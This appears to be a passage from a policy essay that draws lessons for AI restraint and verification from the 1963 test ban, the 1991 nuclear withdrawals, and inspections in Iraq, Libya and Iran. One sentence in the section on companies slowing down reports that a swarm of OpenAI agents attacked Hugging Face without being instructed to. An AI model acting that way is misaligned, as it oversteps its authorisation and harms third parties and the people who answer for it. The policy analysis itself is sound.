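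The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. To win over the American military and the Senate, Kennedy promised to continue underground testing, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improve detection. These promises addressed the weakness that the Soviet Union had exposed in 1961.

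In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that by autumn the administration feared expectations were too high and did not want further accommodation before an election year. The Soviet Union had begun to make its own offers, and Washington had to match them or spoil the mood. Allies objected too. Time's *Cold War* reports that the West German government feared the treaty and a proposed non-aggression agreement would raise East Germany's status.

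The steps continued after Kennedy's death in November. The Belfer Center's account includes reciprocal cuts in defense budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material. The center says Etzioni missed those made under President Johnson. According to Russia Matters, the two governments consulted informally before announcing each step but did not verify the steps or negotiate them in detail. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

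It is less clear that Kennedy was following GRIT. Russia Matters says that he drew on Osgood's ideas, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Efforts to negotiate a test ban also predated the speech. By April 1961 Kennedy had decided to continue Eisenhower's efforts to ban all nuclear tests, according to the Hoover Institution, and Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a reason to seek calmer relations.

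The early concessions gave up little. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, and the Soviet Union was relying less on bombers and more on missiles. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that talks on limiting strategic weapons should have followed in 1963, but they began only in 1969. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out roughly two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing the 1963 test ban treaty. The thaw therefore produced a lasting limit where verification was easy, but did little to slow weapons development.

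### Evidence from experiments and diplomatic records

Psychologists have tested Osgood's ideas by having volunteers play many rounds of versions of the prisoner's dilemma, for points or small sums, against an opponent whose moves the experimenter controls. In the GRIT condition, the opponent announces that it will cooperate and then does so. For comparison, other volunteers face a silent opponent, a competitive one, or one that copies their last move. Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation* (1978) and concluded that it supported GRIT, and that people cooperated more when an opponent announced its intentions and kept its word.

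Copying the other player's last move punishes cheating, but it can leave two hostile players punishing each other indefinitely. GRIT gives them a way to stop. The experiments support this explanation, but their players could see the rules, the payoffs and usually each other's moves. They also risked losing only a few points if exploited, and did not have to persuade generals or allies.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman analyzed records of events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, with each event scored from very hostile to very cooperative. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each government's behavior depended on its own recent behavior and on what the others had done. Governments were strongly inclined to continue as before, but they also tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. In simulations, sustained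 initiatives did better than isolated gestures.

These results fit Osgood's advice to persist. But records of events include governments' statements as well as their actions, and a friendly speech is easier to reciprocate than a cut in weapons. The study is therefore stronger evidence that conciliation improves relations than that it leads to verified limits.

### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest exchange of unilateral steps came as the Soviet Union was breaking up. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from overseas and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. He also ordered short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, took strategic bombers off alert, and invited Moscow to take comparable steps.

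Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships. He also suspended nuclear tests for a year. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992. By that May, the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics were in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent nine years negotiating the treaty on strategic weapons that they signed in July 1991.

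These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were fast partly because they contained no verification. The two countries did not exchange lists of warheads or send inspectors to watch them being destroyed. Outside estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to more than 21,000, so nobody could say exactly how many Russia should have destroyed. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not fully kept its promises about weapons for its ground forces. Russia replied that the initiatives were political commitments with no legal force. The United States was still making similar complaints more than a decade later.

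The 1991 initiatives removed thousands of weapons from ships and forward bases but created no system for settling later disputes. They followed years of improving relations, including Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its scattered weapons. Rival AI powers might act as quickly if they shared a similar fear, for example that criminals were about to steal a dangerous model.

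### Whether conciliation needed deterrence

A defender of MAIM could say that conciliation worked in these cases because deterrence backed it. Kennedy could safely stop testing in the atmosphere because the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Bush could give up short-range weapons because he kept thousands of long-range ones. Osgood himself thought the power to retaliate made limited risks acceptable. Some of the laboratory work also suggests that people trust a conciliatory opponent more if it has the power to punish them and does not use it.

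Deterrence poorly explains why the rival reciprocated, however. The United States could have devastated the Soviet Union both in 1961, when Moscow ended the testing moratorium, and in 1963, when Moscow matched Kennedy's steps. A secure arsenal limits what a state loses if its rival ignores a concession, but it gives the rival little reason to make one in return. The memory of the Cuban crisis probably gave Khrushchev such a reason, and here the defender of MAIM has a better case.

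Retaliation of this kind also differs from sabotage because it answers an attack rather than starting one. Kennedy and Bush both kept the means to retaliate, but Kennedy did not threaten to bomb Soviet test sites if Khrushchev refused to stop testing, and Bush did not threaten Soviet depots. A government could similarly offer a pause in AI while keeping its nuclear forces, chips and research staff. The historical record supports this approach better than it supports pairing conciliation with a standing threat against the rival's data centers.

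### Companies that slow down

So far, companies have made the clearest unilateral moves in AI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He cited AI systems' growing role in building their successors and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which had not been instructed to carry it out. His title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies urged restraint, though they had no power to commit their employers to it.

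Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would then coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that OpenAI promised to match it. This was reciprocation between commercial rivals in the same country. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

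Anthropic went further on 30 November. It had delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, according to the same report.

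The delay may have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he says his model probably understates the effect slightly. He expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Lifland estimates that continuing it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points to another sacrifice by Anthropic, moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

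These steps meet some of Osgood's rules. Anthropic announced the access for evaluators in advance and has since begun providing it. It did not make the training delay conditional on a rival's response, and it kept the ability to resume. It has also taken several kinds of steps. But it disclosed the delay only after the delay had begun, and said it would extend it if safety work fell short, so the length did not depend on what other companies did. OpenAI invited nothing in return for its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

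Amodei's plan differs most from GRIT in its approach to China. His September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centers. Osgood wanted each step to show a sincere intention to reduce international tension, whereas Amodei mainly wanted to make AI safer while keeping the American lead. It is therefore unfair to call his plan a failed attempt at GRIT, but a Chinese official had little reason to read it as a concession.

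### How Beijing read the essay

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

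The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, was less dismissive. It saw the essay as an attempt to blunt Chinese competition, but also urged cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed a planned dialogue between the two governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This openness to talks is weaker than reciprocation, which would be a Chinese developer delaying a training run or a ministry requiring one to do so.

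President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing therefore heard a call for tighter chip controls, which resembled existing American policy, and an offer of restraint that the American government refused to endorse. Even a more generous offer from Anthropic would have had this problem, because a company can stop only its own work, whereas Kennedy could stop American tests in the atmosphere. The company's competitors may also use the time to overtake it.

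### A national halt as a signal

Barnett and Scher's 2025 agenda raises the possibility that the United States could halt AI development at home and then negotiate an international halt. They argue that the domestic halt would gain time and give a "clear and costly signal" that Washington takes the dangers seriously. They do not expect a halt by one country to last, and they think it depends on a large American lead. If the lead is small or has disappeared, China would have to stop at the same time.

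A signal is persuasive if a government that did not mean it would be unlikely to send it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing puts the chance that Washington sincerely wants limits at 30 percent. It thinks a sincere government would halt advanced AI work for several months with probability 0.8, and an insincere one with probability 0.05. If the halt happens, Beijing should raise its estimate to about 87 percent (0.24 out of 0.275). A six-week delay by one company is weaker evidence because it gives up little, so an insincere government could accept it much more easily. If the probabilities for that delay are 0.8 and 0.7, the estimate rises only to about 33 percent.

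The obvious objection to a halt is that China would use it to catch up. If the lead is 6 to 12 months and China continues at the same speed, a six-month halt would erase half to all of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Anthropic argued in another 2026 paper that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their advantage or making it easier for China to catch up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a marginal lead in AI models would give either country military domination. If he is right, a temporary halt would do less harm than Amodei fears.

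Lifland would take the risk. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to "signal seriousness to China", then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many more years than the American lead provides, so an international agreement will probably be necessary in any case. His plan depends on detecting Chinese progress in time and keeping American teams ready to resume.

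Chip controls make this choice harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has a lead and other ways of slowing China. Tightening the controls during a pause would protect that lead, but it would also give Beijing good reason to see the pause as part of a plan to contain China. Leaving existing controls in place would be closer to Osgood's rule about keeping one's strength, and Washington could relax one of them as a later step if China reciprocated.

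A waiting period would be easier to extend gradually than a complete halt. Amodei suggests that the law should initially require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Washington could announce such a rule, invite Beijing to adopt its own, and lengthen the period if Beijing did so. But Beijing would need a way to check that American companies were obeying the rule, and satellites cannot show what happens inside data centers. Kennedy did not have this problem with atmospheric nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union could detect any that the United States carried out.

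## Iraq and Libya: opening up under threat of attack

A state that wants to prove what its data centers are doing has to give outsiders access. If it also fears attack, openness might calm its rivals or show them where to strike. Iraq and Libya both had to decide whether to be open about their weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq disarmed largely in secret and admitted inspectors for most of the 1990s, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes that December, and eight years later Western governments helped rebels overthrow its leader.

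### A bombed reactor and a hidden programme

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor complex that international inspectors were already monitoring. Drawing on captured Iraqi records, *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) finds that Saddam Hussein responded by giving the nuclear programme more money and deciding to bury future sites. His scientists avoided foreign purchases that might alert spies, and Israel first heard of the secret uranium work in 1989. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb within six months, but the 1991 Gulf War stopped it.

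This is good evidence that an attack can lead a country to make its programme secret. The raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and Iraq moved the work to sites closed to them.

### Disarmament without proof

After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 barred Iraq from having WMD or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and tied sanctions relief to its cooperation with inspectors. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the nuclear program. Inspectors uncovered plans for a uranium enrichment plant at Al-Furat and a nuclear weapons research site at Al-Atheer. Saddam let inspectors destroy the buildings at Al-Atheer rather than admit their purpose. By 1998 UNSCOM had dismantled most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities, according to the Washington Institute's *Disarming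 Iraq* (1999).

Iraq had also destroyed many weapons itself. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what foreigners already knew. In 1991 officials secretly destroyed most of the rest, along with records that could have proved it. They expected the inspections to be short, but inspectors spent years asking for evidence that no longer existed.

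In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and described biological warheads and the 1990 crash programme. Iraqi officials then packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on his farm, hinted that inspectors should look there, and blamed him for the concealment. The CIA concluded in 2004 that major concealment had ended in 1995. But at the time, the new admissions persuaded Western analysts that Iraq was skilled at deception and was probably hiding more.

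Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes how each Iraqi admission made sanctions less likely to end, while denial also kept them in place. She adds that Iraqi leaders struggled to get subordinates to carry out their policy. Pauly thinks her account blames Iraqi disorder too much, because Washington never convinced Baghdad that compliance would bring sanctions relief. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its WMD obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

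The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Its 2004 report, named after its head, Charles Duelfer, found that Iraq had no WMD and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Pauly thinks Saddam had given up that plan within a few years of the Gulf War. If Duelfer was right, even a perfectly informed American government would have wanted inspectors to stay in Iraq permanently.

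### Spies among the inspectors

Inspections also threatened Saddam's life. While UNSCOM was at work, the United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), relying largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, says that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Iraqi officials obstructed few visits to other sites.

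In 1998 the UN agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight Iraqi presidential sites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Anatomy of Clinton's Failure in Iraq* objected that some of the diplomats might warn Baghdad before an inspection. The arrangement made the visits safer for Saddam but possibly less effective at detecting violations.

Iraq stopped cooperating in August, and in October Congress made Saddam's overthrow official American policy. Inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The strikes were meant to force Iraq to cooperate, but Saddam then refused all inspections for nearly four years.

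Saddam Hussein readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. A threat can therefore get inspectors into a country, as it had in 1991. But President George W. Bush had said that April that he had decided Saddam had to go, and Pauly concludes that by then Iraq could have done nothing to prevent the war.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could have avoided war if full inspections had not endangered the regime. Their argument depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who stress fear of WMD and terrorism and those who stress American dominance. If the second group is right, accepting inspections could not have saved Saddam. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that inspectors could have settled the question at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked after Saddam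 had fallen, when inspections could no longer endanger his regime.

### When inspection leaves room for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement requires inspection that reveals enough to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

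An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Let t be the intensity of inspection, from 0 to 1, and also the chance of catching a cheat. The host gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught, so its expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − t) − 6t, or 4 − 10t. Cheating no longer benefits the host once t reaches 0.4.

Inspection also helps the rival plan an attack. The attack's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6t, and the rival attacks if that chance exceeds 0.5. The host can safely accept any t up to 0.5, so a deal is possible when t is between 0.4 and 0.5.

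If the forbidden project is more valuable, so that undetected cheating gains 9, the host expects 9 − 15t from cheating, and t must reach 0.6 to deter it. An attack would then succeed with probability 0.56, so the rival attacks and no deal is possible. A deal becomes possible again if inspectors learn less that is useful to an attacker. If the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.3t, it is only 0.38 when t is 0.6, and even perfect inspection would not prompt an attack.

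| Gain from undetected cheating | Rival's chance of a successful attack | Lowest t that deters cheating | Highest t the host can accept | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 + 0.6t | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.2 + 0.6t | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 9 | 0.2 + 0.3t | 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes |

A harsher punishment could also make a deal possible in the second case. If the penalty for getting caught were 9 instead of 6, a t of 0.5 would be enough. A supporter of MAIM could argue that the threat of sabotage supplies this extra punishment. But a government that is readier to punish cheating may also be readier to attack an honest host. If the rival attacked whenever its chance of success exceeded 0.4, the host could accept a t of at most about 0.33, and there would again be no deal.

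### Weakness as a secret

Coe and Vaynman also test their theory on the years between the world wars. States could count each other's battleships using spies and newspapers, but limits on armies and aircraft required inspectors, since a factory could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. Inspection had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its naval leaders feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

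Britain feared giving an attacker a list of targets, but it also wanted to hide its weakness from both a friendly country and possible enemies. A government that is behind in AI might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, because proof that it was behind could encourage the leading country to tighten chip controls or refuse a bargain.

In the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, once they had better satellites. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

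### Libya's bargain and Gaddafi's fall

Muammar Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear bomb in 1970. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, a companion chapter on Libya, Pauly finds that American air strikes in 1986, which hit one of Gaddafi's homes, made him want a nuclear deterrent more. In the late 1990s Washington stopped demanding his removal. It also separated its demands, linking UN sanctions to the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and American sanctions to WMD. Libya handed over two suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. But Gaddafi still hedged, and in late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid at least $100 million for a uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who ran a nuclear black market.

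Secret talks with Britain and the United States on Libya's weapons began in March 2003. Gaddafi feared the two governments would use any confession as an excuse to attack him. In October they seized enrichment equipment from a ship bound for Libya. They told him privately instead of announcing it, and his son later said this discretion had reassured him. In November they gave Libyan officials a recording of Khan discussing the purchase. Once Libya saw how much the two governments knew, it had less to lose by admitting the rest. In December it showed visiting experts its warhead designs, and on 19 December it announced that it would give up its WMD. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan had left the country.

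Bush credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to open up. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, instead credit a balance of credible force and diplomacy that required Libya to change its policies but not its government. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) points out that the Bush administration made no explicit threats and set no deadlines. The timing also suggests that fear alone doesn't explain the decision. Libya approached Britain before the invasion, and when Saddam's capture on 13 December 2003 made Gaddafi hesitate, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to telephone him and promise that London and Washington would respond well. The threat probably helped, but Libya opened up only after its opponents had limited their demands and offered it something in return.

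In 2006 Britain promised in writing not to use force against Libya, but in 2011 Britain and the United States intervened in the country's civil war and helped topple Gaddafi, whom rebels killed that October. According to Pauly, when President Obama's advisers debated the intervention, they barely discussed its effect on other states that the United States wanted to disarm.

North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare the country for invasion. But North Korea had first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so Libya's fate can at most have confirmed a choice North Korea had already made. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* draws a more favorable lesson, that the 2003 bargain kept a nuclear danger out of Libya's civil war. That is a good reason for other countries to want such bargains, but it would not persuade a leader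 in Gaddafi's position.

Gaddafi faced a commitment problem, because nobody could bind future British and American governments to the bargain. Inspections did not cause his fall, since the intervention did not depend on anything inspectors had learned. A state that gave up an advanced AI project would face the same commitment problem even if inspections revealed no secrets.

### What an AI project could disclose

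Anyone deciding what to disclose about an AI program should weigh how much each disclosure would reassure a rival against how much it would help a saboteur or thief.

| Disclosure | What a rival learns about compliance | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The owner is not hiding this site | A target, though satellites can usually find a large site anyway |
| Size and power supply | The most computing the site could do | A guide to which sites and power lines matter most |
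| Purpose of the computing | Whether the site is doing forbidden work | Possibly the owner's methods, software and key staff |
| Cooling controls and security layout | Almost nothing | A way to shut the site down or break in |
| Where the weights are stored | Almost nothing | A route to stealing the model |

The location and size of computing sites are fairly safe to disclose because a capable rival can already estimate them. In the example, disclosing them would barely raise the chance of a successful attack. But they don't reveal what the computing is for. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. The plants that produce bomb material are large, few and slow, while turning that material into a bomb is quick and could happen at many military bases. Checking for bomb-making therefore requires access to more secrets than checking the production of material.

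What a site is used for is the hardest thing to disclose safely. The host could put its most advanced work in a separate building so that inspectors had no reason to enter military or commercial sites, but a saboteur would then know which building to hit. It could instead use methods that confirm compliance without exposing code or weights. An independent inspectorate might also help if neither side could place spies in it, as the CIA did in UNSCOM.

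The risk of theft makes the problem worse for AI than it was in Iraq. The layout of Saddam's palaces was useful mainly to people who meant to overthrow him. A rival that copied a model's weights would gain at once, without attacking anyone. The state leading in AI therefore has more to lose from theft, while a state that is behind may worry more about sabotage.

An AI developer that quietly stopped a forbidden project and deleted its model would be in much the same position as Iraq after it secretly destroyed weapons, because it would struggle to prove that no copy survived. It would do better to keep its records and let inspectors watch the shutdown, even though the records would reveal how far the project had got.

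### Separating military AI from civilian AI

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this affects cooperation between states that want to limit military uses without losing civilian ones. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart.

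One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable through common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The standards would reduce what inspectors needed to examine, but they don't address the fear behind MAIM well. A private company could build superintelligence in a civilian data center, and labeling it non-military would not reassure anyone.

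Coe and Vaynman mention a cruder solution, in which the powers between the world wars could have banned all mechanized vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies could then have detected violations without inspectors, but countries would have had to give up cars and trucks. A ban on all large AI training runs would similarly be easier to check than a ban on dangerous ones, but governments would lose the useful models as well.

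### Whether secrecy invites attack

Mueller's chapter in the same volume sorts ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection may include hiding facilities, which makes reassurance harder. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have achieved. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give governments a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed because companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety.

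The Iraqi case partly supports Kreps. American intelligence agencies had so little direct evidence in 2002 that they relied almost entirely on the assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Iraq's earlier skill at deception made the lack of evidence look suspicious. But in the 1980s secrecy protected Iraq's nuclear work for years, because its enemies did not know about it. Secrecy seems most dangerous when a rival knows enough to be afraid but too little to rule out the worst. The largest AI projects are probably in that position, since outsiders can see the buildings and the spending but not the research.

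Libya's talks suggest a more limited method than full openness, in which a worried government privately shows the other side what it has found and asks for an explanation. Washington could give Beijing satellite images and power estimates for an unexplained data center, and Beijing could answer questions about that site without opening others. The government asking the questions would also have to take a risk, as the CIA did when it endangered an informant in Khan's network by seizing Libya's shipment.

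## Iran: sabotage, sanctions and the nuclear deal

Unlike Libya, Iran learned to build its own nuclear equipment, and since 2003 foreign governments have tried to stop it with trade offers, sanctions, malicious software, assassinations and air strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". In 2015 Iran accepted tight limits and close inspection. By November 2026 it still let inspectors visit only one nuclear site, a power plant at Bushehr. Both results followed pressure, so the kind and timing of that pressure matter, as does what other governments were offering Iran at the time.

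### The suspension of 2003 to 2005

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret plant at Natanz for enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes, can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

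In October 2003, six months after American troops took Baghdad, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. That December it began applying the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to sites and information. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in the autumn of 2003, mainly because its secret work had been exposed and because of the pressure that followed. Fear of invasion probably helped, though it is hard to say how much.

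The Europeans, backed by Washington, wanted the suspension to become permanent. In March 2005 Iran offered instead to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under constant inspection and to expand in stages. In August the Europeans offered trade and a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel if Iran gave up enrichment altogether. Iran refused and restarted a uranium plant at Isfahan, just as a hard-line president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, took office. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. Inspectors lost the access the protocol had given them, although no sabotage is known to have taken place by then.

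### Stuxnet, the killings and the oil sanctions

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. The New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel, and neither government has acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. Some American officials thought the damage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Other analysts doubted this, because Iran replaced the machines within months and kept producing enriched uranium. It began enriching to nearly 20 percent in February 2010. Iran attended talks in December 2010 and January 2011, but they produced no agreement. Inspectors kept their access to Natanz.

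Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, whom the government then put in charge of its atomic energy organization. Iran blamed Israel. An Iranian diplomat told the Security Council in January 2012 that the killers might have used information from IAEA interviews. Nobody has shown that they did, but the accusation gave Iran a reason, or a pretext, for keeping its scientists away from inspectors.

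Iran had started hiding and burying its work before this. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to build protected sites because of growing threats of military attack. That explanation is plausible for Fordow, but Iran had also kept Natanz secret before those threats became serious.

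The Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran in June 2010. In 2012 the United States began to penalize foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value. The sanctions did not slow Iran's installation of centrifuges. It had fewer than 200 running in 2003 and had installed about 19,000 by the end of 2013.

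### The Oman channel

American officials met Iranian officials secretly in Oman in July 2012, the month the European oil embargo took full effect, but the meeting produced little. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior delegation back in March 2013 and later described the talks in his memoirs. He told the Iranians that Washington was willing to explore a limited enrichment program if Iran accepted strict, long-lasting constraints. Earlier American governments had insisted that Iran stop enriching before serious talks could begin.

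Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had allowed this channel while Ahmadinejad was still president, so it did not begin because of a change of government. Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the 2003 suspension, won the presidency in June 2013 on a promise to get sanctions eased. His election may explain why the talks then moved quickly.

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal that November. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, eliminated its stock of 20 percent uranium in the form easiest to enrich further, and let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow daily. In return, it received about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Under the deal, a final agreement would include an Iranian enrichment program, with limits both sides would define.

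### What the 2015 deal limited

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in July 2015.

| | Before the interim deal | Under the JCPOA | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Nearly 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | Several thousand kilograms and growing | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
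| Fordow | Enriching uranium | No uranium on site | 15 years |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About a year | At least 10 years |

Breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb itself would have taken longer. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and enriching natural uranium into enough material for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 of them. Iran's basic centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 machines could do about 4,550 a year and would have needed about 13 months to produce that material. The permitted stock of enriched uranium would have shortened the time somewhat.

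A year's warning was useful only if inspectors could detect a breakout at once. They had daily access to Natanz and used electronic seals and cameras there. They were also to monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25, because a secret plant would need both centrifuges and uranium. If Iran refused access to a suspected site, a procedure lasting up to 24 days would settle the dispute. Any of the Western powers could also restore the UN sanctions without a veto, a provision known as snapback.

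### The American withdrawal and the sabotage of 2020 and 2021

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. His administration restored the sanctions and demanded an end to enrichment. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. Its oil exports fell further than in 2013, but the two governments held no nuclear talks.

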